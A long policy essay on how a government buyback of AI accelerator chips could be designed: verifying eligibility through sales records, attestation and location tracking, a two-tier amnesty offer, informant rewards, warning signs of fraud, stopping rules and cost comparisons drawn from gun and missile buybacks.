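Each accelerator has a serial number, which its manufacturer should be able to match to a production date and a first buyer. Officials could use those records to refuse any chip made after the cut-off, even one with a convincing invoice. They should copy the manufacturer's sales records when talks begin and compare them with production figures and customs data. Officials should not rely on the manufacturer alone, because prosecutors in Taiwan have accused Nvidia insiders of helping smugglers.

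Someone could copy the serial number of an eligible chip onto another one. Officials can guard against this by using remote attestation, a feature of recent accelerators, to confirm a chip's identity. The chip signs a message with a secret key stored inside it, and officials check the signature against the manufacturer's records. This check would also expose most counterfeits, but broken and older chips may need a physical inspection instead.

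A matching serial number does not prove that the seller got the chip legally. In the smuggling cases described earlier, a front company bought the hardware and a broker then sent it to China. The manufacturer's records would list the front company as the owner. If that company bought the chips back from their users, it could present itself as a legitimate owner and claim the full price.

The program needs evidence of where a chip was running. A data center could show electricity bills, a hosting contract or a site inspection report from before the cut-off. None of these is conclusive, but a company would struggle to produce a year's electricity bills for a thousand chips it never installed.

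Honest owners will sometimes fail these tests too. For example, a university lab may have bought used chips from a startup that has since closed and can't confirm the sale. Officials could instead trace the chips from the first buyer through bank payments and shipping records. This is more work than checking an invoice, but reasonable for a chip worth many thousands of dollars.

### Location records and the Chip Security Act

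Better evidence may come from the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to write rules that make exporters either track where their most powerful chips are or keep checking inventories of them. On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

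The bill doesn't mandate one technology. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, describes ping-based location verification. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than 150 kilometers away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look more distant, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one in Singapore unless someone had stolen its secret key.

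The method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, according to CAIS Action Fund, and needs only a software update. Owners of isolated data centers could instead use on-site audits or certifications by American companies that control the chips. The bill does not allow the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia never put this in writing, though CAIS Action Fund says prototypes already work on H100s and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification technically feasible.

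Nvidia has since taken a step toward tracking chips on its own initiative. Faisal reports that the company will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate their chips for government audits.

Location records could help buyback officials establish when a chip crossed a border. Suppose a chip last reported its location from Malaysia two weeks ago, after the buyback was announced, and a seller now offers it in China. Officials can refuse to pay because the chip must have crossed the border after the announcement. A chip that stopped reporting two years ago is more likely to belong to the stock already hidden in China before the announcement.

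Most chips that have already been smuggled will lack a location history, because their owners have no reason to install tracking software. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites one group's estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Even for tracked chips, a record accurate to 50 miles shows the region but not the building. Companies would hold the data and report to the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so a buyback agency would need separate permission to see older records.

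### Limits, whole units and dealers

Limiting how many items each owner can redeem can prevent some abuse, such as in Utica, where one seller arrived with 60 freshly printed gun parts. For documented chips, the natural limit is the number in the owner's records before the cut-off. A company that owned 400 chips on that date could redeem up to 400, and only chips whose serial numbers match those records.

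The limit is harder to set for undocumented chips. If the program accepted at most 16 from each person, someone with a hidden cluster of 1,000 would have to divide them among more than 60 people or keep most of them. Officials could pay for small numbers immediately and investigate larger offers before paying. Investigations might scare off some owners, but refusing large offers would leave the largest clusters in place.

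The program should pay for a complete accelerator that passes a standard test, and pay the same amount whether it arrives alone or in a server. Suppose it paid $15,000 for each H100 and $130,000 for a server holding eight. An owner of eight loose chips, worth $120,000 separately, could gain $10,000 by putting them in an old server. If the server rate were $110,000, owners would take servers apart. A rate of $120,000 removes both incentives. Owners could keep or sell the rest of the server once inspectors had taken the chips.

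Manufacturers should be ineligible, but excluding them by name won't stop a subsidiary or friendly customer from redeeming their chips, so the production-date rule has to apply to everyone. A separate settlement could reimburse dealers for what they paid for the chips they hold that were made before the cut-off.

Western Australia's rule suggests how to treat dealers who buy chips during the program. A dealer who buys a chip from an eligible owner could redeem it at the price the owner would have received. Small owners could then sell to a nearby dealer instead of shipping hardware to a government office. But the dealer should have to name the previous owner, because otherwise a chip with no documented history could gain one just by being sold to a dealer.

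### A two-tier offer

Requiring strict proof of origin for every chip would exclude most of the hidden stock, so a program could make two offers. Owners who documented where their chips came from would receive the full price. Anyone else could surrender a chip for a lower payment and protection from prosecution, if the chip was made before the cut-off date.

Suppose that after a ban, an H100 sells legally for $15,000 within the country and $12,000 abroad, and transport costs $1,000. The program pays $15,000 for a documented chip and $6,000 under the amnesty. The table shows what someone could gain by cheating. The figures are invented except for the manufacturing cost of $3,320, which is Raymond James's estimate.

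| Attempt | Gain per chip if it succeeds | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Import a chip and forge proof of an earlier purchase | $2,000 | Manufacturer's sales records |
| Pass off a smuggled chip as a documented one | $9,000 more than the amnesty pays | Electronic identity check |
| Claim full price through the front company that first bought it | $9,000 more than the amnesty pays | Proof of where it ran before the cut-off |
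| Import a chip for the amnesty payment | Loss of $7,000 | The low payment |
| Make a new chip for the amnesty payment | $2,680 | Production date |
| Steal a chip and surrender it under the amnesty | $6,000 | Register of stolen serial numbers |

Claims for the full price need the strictest checks because they offer the largest reward for false documents. A dealer who could make a smuggled chip look legitimate might split $9,000 with its owner. On a thousand chips they would split $9 million, which is enough to bribe someone with access to the records. Officials should therefore compare records from several organizations and check a random sample of approved claims.

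The amnesty relies more on its low payment to deter traders. They may still profit if they find a cheaper source of chips, such as the forced sale of a bankrupt data center. If traders supplied a third of the chips surrendered under the amnesty, the program would spend $9,000 for each chip from the old hidden stock, which is still less than the full price. If they supplied nine-tenths, it would spend $60,000 for each chip from that stock.

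Protection from prosecution is useful because it is worth more to an existing owner than to a new smuggler. Take an owner who expects to make $9,000 by keeping a smuggled H100 and sees a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty for having bought it. Protection is worth $5,000 to that owner, so with a $6,000 payment the whole offer is worth $11,000. A trader who has not yet broken the law gains nothing from the protection, because not importing a chip also avoids the penalty.

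This works only if the amnesty is limited to offenses committed before the announcement. Otherwise, a trader could smuggle in chips without fearing a fine at the redemption office. Officials often won't know when an undocumented chip crossed the border, so some later smugglers will benefit from the amnesty anyway. But officials could prosecute a trader when shipping records or the chip's last reported location prove that it crossed after the announcement.

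The protection must also apply in every country that might prosecute. A Chinese company could receive an amnesty from its own government and still face American charges for breaking export controls, so a domestic amnesty may do little to protect managers who travel abroad. Member countries would need to recognize one another's amnesties and agree not to use the serial numbers of surrendered chips against sellers, though they could still use them to pursue suppliers.

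Some people will object to paying anyone who broke the law, and Australia has chosen not to make such payments. Paying smugglers now may also lead future smugglers to expect the same. But an owner who gets nothing has less reason to give up a working chip. Paying $6,000 for each of the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 would cost $840 million, compared with $2.1 billion at the full price in the example.

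Owners who bought their chips legally but lost the papers should still have a chance to get the full payment. The program could pay them $6,000 at once and the other $9,000 if they find adequate proof within a year.

Neither payment would tempt a company that could sell a B300 server at Shenzhen prices. To attract such owners, the amnesty would have to include the right to keep using the server in a monitored facility.

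### Paying for information instead

Governments can also pay people to report hidden chips. A $5 million reward to an engineer who reveals a cluster of 1,000 B300s comes to $5,000 per chip. Buying the same chips for $28,000 each would cost $28 million, and would work only if the owner wanted to sell. The reward also gives the owner no money to buy replacements.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create rewards of this kind for reports of export-control violations, giving informants 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. The bill remains a proposal and was not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defense bill in early December 2026.

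Rewards under the proposed rules could be large. CAIS Action Fund cites an American company that paid $140 million after its chip-design software helped the Chinese military simulate hypersonic missiles. An informant who exposed that case would have received between $14 million and $42 million.

Offering informants a share of the fine is less useful when the United States cannot collect the fine. An engineer who reported a hidden cluster in China might expose a serious violation and receive nothing because the cluster's owner had no American assets. Under an international agreement, a common fund could pay informants for each chip that inspectors found, whether or not anyone paid a fine.

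Paying a reward per chip creates an opportunity for fraud. Someone could put a hundred obsolete chips in a rented warehouse and have a friend report them. If the chips cost $500 each and the reward were $5,000 per chip, the two would make $450,000, minus any fine they had to pay. The reward for each chip should therefore stay well below its replacement cost. A $5,000 reward would be low enough for a new B300, but the reward for an obsolete chip might have to be only $100.

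Rewards can also make a buyback cheaper. In the earlier example, ten people know about a hidden cluster. If a reward raised each person's yearly chance of reporting it from 3% to 5%, the risk of discovery would rise from 26% to 40%, and the value of keeping a hidden B300 would fall from about $19,000 to $4,000. The program could then offer much less and still persuade the owner to surrender the chip.

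The amnesty for a cluster's owner should end once officials receive a credible report about the cluster. If owners could still claim it after being reported, they would wait until inspectors arrived. This cutoff gives both owners and employees a reason to come forward early, since an employee may report the cluster before the owner does, or the owner may surrender the chips before the employee can claim a reward.

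Some hidden chips are known only to their owner, so nobody else can report them. A person with eight H100s in a spare room may have told nobody, and the electricity use would not attract much attention. A modest payment with an amnesty may be the only offer that could persuade such an owner to turn in the chips.

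## Running the program: warning signs, stopping rules and a worked comparison

Even good eligibility rules will let some of the wrong chips through, so officials need ways to notice when people have started smuggling, making or hoarding chips to sell to the program. Several patterns in the records can be signs of this, though each can also have an innocent cause.

Low demand in the first months is weak evidence that a buyback program has no loophole. In November 2012, Northern Ireland began subsidizing businesses that switched to renewable heat. For medium-sized wood-burning boilers, it paid more per unit of heat than the fuel cost, so owners could profit by producing heat they didn't need. According to the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme*, few businesses applied at first and the scheme came in under budget. By the middle of 2015,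 more people knew about the profit, and applications rose sharply. A chip program could also have a loophole for two years before many traders found it.

### More chips than should exist

New Zealand's gun buyback dealt with more guns than the lowest police estimate of how many prohibited ones there were. That estimate was too rough for the excess to be good evidence that people had imported guns to redeem. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), the low figure of 54,910 assumed that about 5% of the country's guns were prohibited, and the highest figure assumed 20%.

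Police had much better records for military-style semi-automatics, which required a special permit. The records listed 15,037 of these guns. By February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009 and another 4,211 were going through official processes, which left 817 to trace.

A chip program should make the same comparison for each model. If a manufacturer sold 30,000 chips of one model in a country and inspectors find 26,000 in monitored facilities, owners should redeem at most about 4,000. If they redeem 6,000, either the records are wrong or at least 2,000 chips came from elsewhere, and the serial numbers should show which. The world total is too uncertain for this test. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may remain unaccounted for, so a program could buy 100,000 imported chips and still be far below that number.

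A list of missing chips would help more. Suppose investigators have the serial numbers of 500 chips that smugglers diverted before the announcement, and the program collects 9,000 undocumented chips in its first year, including 150 on the list. Since 30% of the listed chips have come in, the hidden stock is probably about 30,000.

By the end of the second year the program has collected 27,000 undocumented chips, of which only 160 are on the list. If all 27,000 had come from the old hidden stock, about 450 would have been on the list. The old stock therefore accounts for roughly 9,600 of them, and traders or manufacturers probably supplied most of the others. Owners of listed chips may fear prosecution more than other owners do, but that was presumably also true in the first year.

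### New chips, repeat sellers and border towns

Unused chips may have been bought for redemption, but they can also have an innocent explanation. In New Zealand's gun buyback, assessors rated 58% of the guns they received as new or nearly new and only 2% as poor, even though the ban had already stopped legal sales. A rifle fired a few times a year can stay in good condition for decades. Similarly, a company may have unused chips because its data center is still waiting for electricity, in which case it should be able to show its application for a power connection.

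The age of the chips is better evidence than their condition. If owners are surrendering only old stock, the typical chip should be about a month older each month. If it is still six months old after a year, new chips are arriving. If the program excludes chips made after a cut-off date, officials should look for an unusual number supposedly made just before it. Production may have been rising then, so they should compare that number with factory output for those weeks.

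Repeat sellers may be traders, but they may also be scrap dealers, bankruptcy administrators or universities replacing their servers in stages. A trader trying to avoid notice will use other people's names, so officials should look for claims that share a bank account, address or phone number. If the program pays immediately for up to 16 chips, many claims for exactly 16 would look suspicious, although two standard servers also hold 16 chips. Fifty supposedly unconnected sellers with chips from the same factory shipment would be harder to explain, unless a reseller confirms that it sold to all of them.

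Officials have to protect these records. In New Zealand, a contractor changed the buyback's computer system without permission, and a user then gained access to 436 people's records. A similar leak from a chip program could show thieves, or a secret project, where to find hidden chips.

A large number of surrenders near a border may only mean that many chips were already there. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong and has a huge electronics trade, so people there would surrender many chips even without smuggling. Officials could compare each region's surrenders with its earlier chip purchases. They could also track surrenders after customs officers close a crossing or search more trucks. If surrenders fall nearby within a few weeks but not inland, traders were probably bringing chips across the border.

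### Market prices and factory orders

A program that buys every eligible chip puts a floor under the market price, because nobody will sell a chip for much less than the government pays. If the price of an H100 has been falling every month but stops at $24,500 while the program pays $25,000, traders may be buying chips on the market and redeeming them for a profit of $500 each.

The two prices could also be close because officials based the redemption price on the market price. They can check which explanation is right by tracking the price of a similar chip that the program does not buy. If that price keeps falling while the H100's stays the same, the program is probably holding up the H100's price.

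A market price far above the redemption price suggests that the offer is too low. The Seattle Times' *Stinger Missiles Aplenty Despite CIA Buyback* (1993) reported that the CIA was paying $68,000 for a missile while the black-market price was reportedly $200,000. At those prices, no trader would have bought Stingers to sell to the CIA. But black-market prices are unreliable, and less than two years earlier dealers had told The Christian Science Monitor that the price was about $80,000. A chip program should use prices from completed sales wherever it can.

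Rising orders for new chips are the hardest sign to interpret, because orders were already growing with demand for AI and buyers may rush to order before a treaty restricts sales. Officials should check whether orders for eligible models are growing faster than orders for similar ineligible ones. They can also ask how a buyer plans to power the chips. Running 5,000 H100s takes about 5 megawatts, so a company that orders that many without a data center or a hosting contract should have to explain why.

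### Responses short of closure

Random audits should start on the first day. If inspectors thoroughly investigate 300 randomly chosen chips and find none that someone made or imported for the payment, they can be 95% confident that such chips make up less than 1% of the total. (If the share were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.) This assumes that the investigation would expose any such chip. Auditors should also check the staff. New Zealand's police reviewed photographs of guns after assessors had valued them, and told assessors not to value guns for people they knew.

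When the warning signs come from one region or chip model, officials can limit monthly purchases of those chips while they investigate and keep the rest of the program running.

A pause in payments can show who was supplying the program. Similarly, a drop in waste gas production exposed the refrigerant plants when their credits ran out. If imports fall or buyers cancel chip orders during the pause, the payment was probably the reason for those imports or orders. The program should still accept chips during a pause and give owners a receipt for later payment. Otherwise, chips that owners were about to turn in will stay available for use.

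Lowering the price tends to drive out traders before owners. Suppose a program pays $25,000 per chip, traders spend $23,000 on each one, and the lowest prices owners would accept are spread evenly between $5,000 and $25,000. Cutting the price to $22,500 would stop every trader but only one owner in eight. If the number of chips surrendered then fell by half, traders had probably been supplying about 43% of them. Some owners might just be waiting for the price to rise again, so officials should watch for several months before drawing this conclusion.

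Any restriction should take effect as soon as officials announce it. Northern Ireland announced limits on its heat subsidy in September 2015, and applications surged before the limits took effect in November. The government closed the scheme to new applicants the following February. It had promised existing participants payments for 20 years, and did not limit those payments until 2017. Participants then challenged the changes in court, so far without success. A chip program should guarantee its price only for chips that officials have already registered and checked.

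### When to stop

Before the program opens, officials should set the most they will pay, *L*, for each chip it removes. If the redemption price is *P* and a share *s* of recent surrenders counts as net removal, each chip removed costs *P*/*s*. The program should stop buying when *s* falls below *P*/*L*. For example, if *P* is $25,000 and *L* is $100,000, the cutoff is 25%.

The calculation should use recent surrenders because an average over the whole program can hide a late decline. Suppose 90% of the first 40,000 chips count as net removal, but only 20% of the next 10,000 do. The overall share is still 76%, or about $33,000 per chip removed, even though each chip removed in the latest group cost $125,000.

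Nobody can observe *s* directly, so officials would have to estimate it from audits and the list of missing chips. An independent body should decide when to end the program, because the agency running it will want to report a growing total.

Surrenders may drop because the hidden stock is nearly gone or because the remaining owners want more money, so a drop is not always a reason to close the program. The missing-chip list can help tell which is happening. If 450 of the 500 listed chips have come in, the program has probably collected most of the hidden stock, but if only 150 have, many owners are holding out.

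### Closing without putting chips back into use

In the Delhi story, breeders released their cobras when the bounty ended. A chip program that closed suddenly could likewise leave traders with thousands of working chips to sell to any buyer.

After Northern Ireland's government capped and cut its heat payments, participants' monthly heat output was 36% lower in early 2021 than in early 2017. A chip buyback program has a harder problem, because chips that nobody redeems still work, whereas boilers do no harm once they stop running for the subsidy.

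Officials should therefore stop accepting new registrations as soon as they announce the closure, then count and seal the chips already registered. They could also make a low final offer for the rest. Suppose a trader paid $22,000 for each chip and could sell it to a legal buyer for $9,000 after the program closed. The trader would accept a final offer of $10,000, but lose $12,000 per chip and have little reason to try again. The offer would fail if a secret project offered $20,000, so inspectors should first visit the largest known holders, including people whose claims the program rejected.

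Settling the last claims takes time after a buyback closes. New Zealand's gun buyback ended on December 20, 2019, but dealers who had registered for it could keep their banned stock until police settled their claims. Nearly two months later, police still had 144 of 517 dealer claims to process, partly because many small dealers had only basic records. Chips should be in monitored storage while claims for them are pending.

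Surrendered chips also have to stay out of use. At public collection events, New Zealand's police bent and crushed each gun in three places with a machine press. They later matched their records against the storage crates and searched the shredded metal for recognizable pieces. The Office of the Auditor-General saw no evidence that any guns had gone missing.

Governments can also undo a buyback by selling their own equipment. CBS News found that many American police departments resold their own guns while holding buybacks. Philadelphia's city council says it has collected 825 guns since 2021, but the city's police resold at least 886 over two decades, including 85 in 2021 and 2022. Government agencies also replace their computers, so a government buying back chips should stop auctioning its old chips.

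### An open offer and a documented offer

The numbers in this comparison are invented. An open program pays $40,000 for any working chip without requiring documents. It collects 90,000 chips for $3.6 billion but removes only 40,000 on net, so each chip removed costs $90,000. A documented program pays $25,000 per chip and requires proof of origin. It collects 50,000 chips for $1.25 billion and removes 42,000 on net, at about $29,800 each.

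The table shows one way this could happen. The same owners with papers take part in both programs, but more of them can afford replacements when the payment is $40,000.

| Source of chips | Open: collected | Open: net removal | Documented: collected | Documented: net removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with papers | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 42,000 |
| Owners of hidden chips without papers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
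| Traders and manufacturers | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 90,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 42,000 |

The hardest figure to know is *U*, the number of hidden chips that only the open offer would reach. The open program removes 30,000 + *U* chips, so it removes more than the documented program when *U* is above 12,000.

| *U* | Net removal, open program | Cost of open program | Cost per chip removed | Extra cost per additional chip removed, compared with the documented program |
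|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | $3.20 billion | $106,700 | Removes fewer |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | $3.60 billion | $90,000 | Removes fewer |
| 12,000 | 42,000 | $3.68 billion | $87,600 | Removes the same number |
| 20,000 | 50,000 | $4.00 billion | $80,000 | $344,000 |
| 50,000 | 80,000 | $5.20 billion | $65,000 | $104,000 |

At the break-even point, the open program costs about $2.4 billion more for the same net removal. The calculation also assumes that nobody who surrenders a hidden chip replaces it. If owners replaced half of the hidden chips they surrendered, the open program would need to collect 24,000 of them to break even.

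These totals count every chip equally, which favors the documented program, because inspectors might have monitored most of its chips anyway. Suppose only a tenth of the chips removed, on net, from owners with papers would otherwise have run unmonitored. The documented program then removes 4,200 unmonitored chips at about $298,000 each. The open program removes 13,000 at about $277,000 each, and breaks even when *U* is just 1,200.

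A program could avoid choosing between the two by making the two-tier offer described earlier. If it added a $10,000 amnesty payment to the documented offer and collected 6,000 of the 10,000 hidden chips plus 1,000 from traders, it would spend another $70 million, or about $11,700 for each hidden chip. The combined program would remove 10,200 unmonitored chips for $1.32 billion. The open program would remove 2,800 more but cost an extra $2.28 billion, or about $814,000 for each additional chip.

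### What the last hidden chips are worth

Whether those 2,800 chips justify the extra money depends on who has them. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 2,800 H100s in one cluster could reach the banned level of training in about four days, but 700 people with four each would not need to register.

One way to decide is to multiply the fall in the chance of a serious violation by the harm a violation would do, then compare the result with the extra cost. If a violation would do $1 trillion of harm, lowering the chance by 0.23 percentage points would justify the open offer's extra $2.28 billion. People who think a violation could lead to human extinction would pay the extra for a much smaller reduction.

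The open offer could make a violation more likely. They should worry more about that than about the cost, which for them is a weak objection. In the example, the program pays traders and manufacturers $1.2 billion for 30,000 chips. Some of that money would pay for smuggling routes that a secret project could later use.

Missile buybacks suggest that neither a high price nor a low one reliably brings in the last dangerous items. The CIA's expensive program had recovered only a fraction of the Stingers by 1994, according to the Roanoke Times. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2006) cites a report that the $500 offer in Iraq had brought in 317 missiles for a little over $100,000. That number is equal to 6 to 8% of the 4,000 to 5,000 missiles that insurgents may have had access to.

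The most dangerous chips may not be for sale. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents whose operators are actively concealing them. Anyone able to hide a cluster that large probably has a government's help and little interest in a buyback. The extra $2.28 billion could instead pay 15,000 investigators $150,000 each for a year.

A high open offer makes more sense if the missing chips belong to many small owners, because a secret project could otherwise buy them one owner at a time. Before the main program opens, officials could test whether they do by buying 500 undocumented chips at $40,000 each, for a total of $20 million. In the original example, a quarter of undocumented chips come from the old hidden stock, so about 125 of the 500 would come from it. If *U* were 50,000, about 310 would. Traders might respond faster than frightened owners,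 so officials should spread the purchases over several months and investigate where each chip came from before deciding whether to continue.
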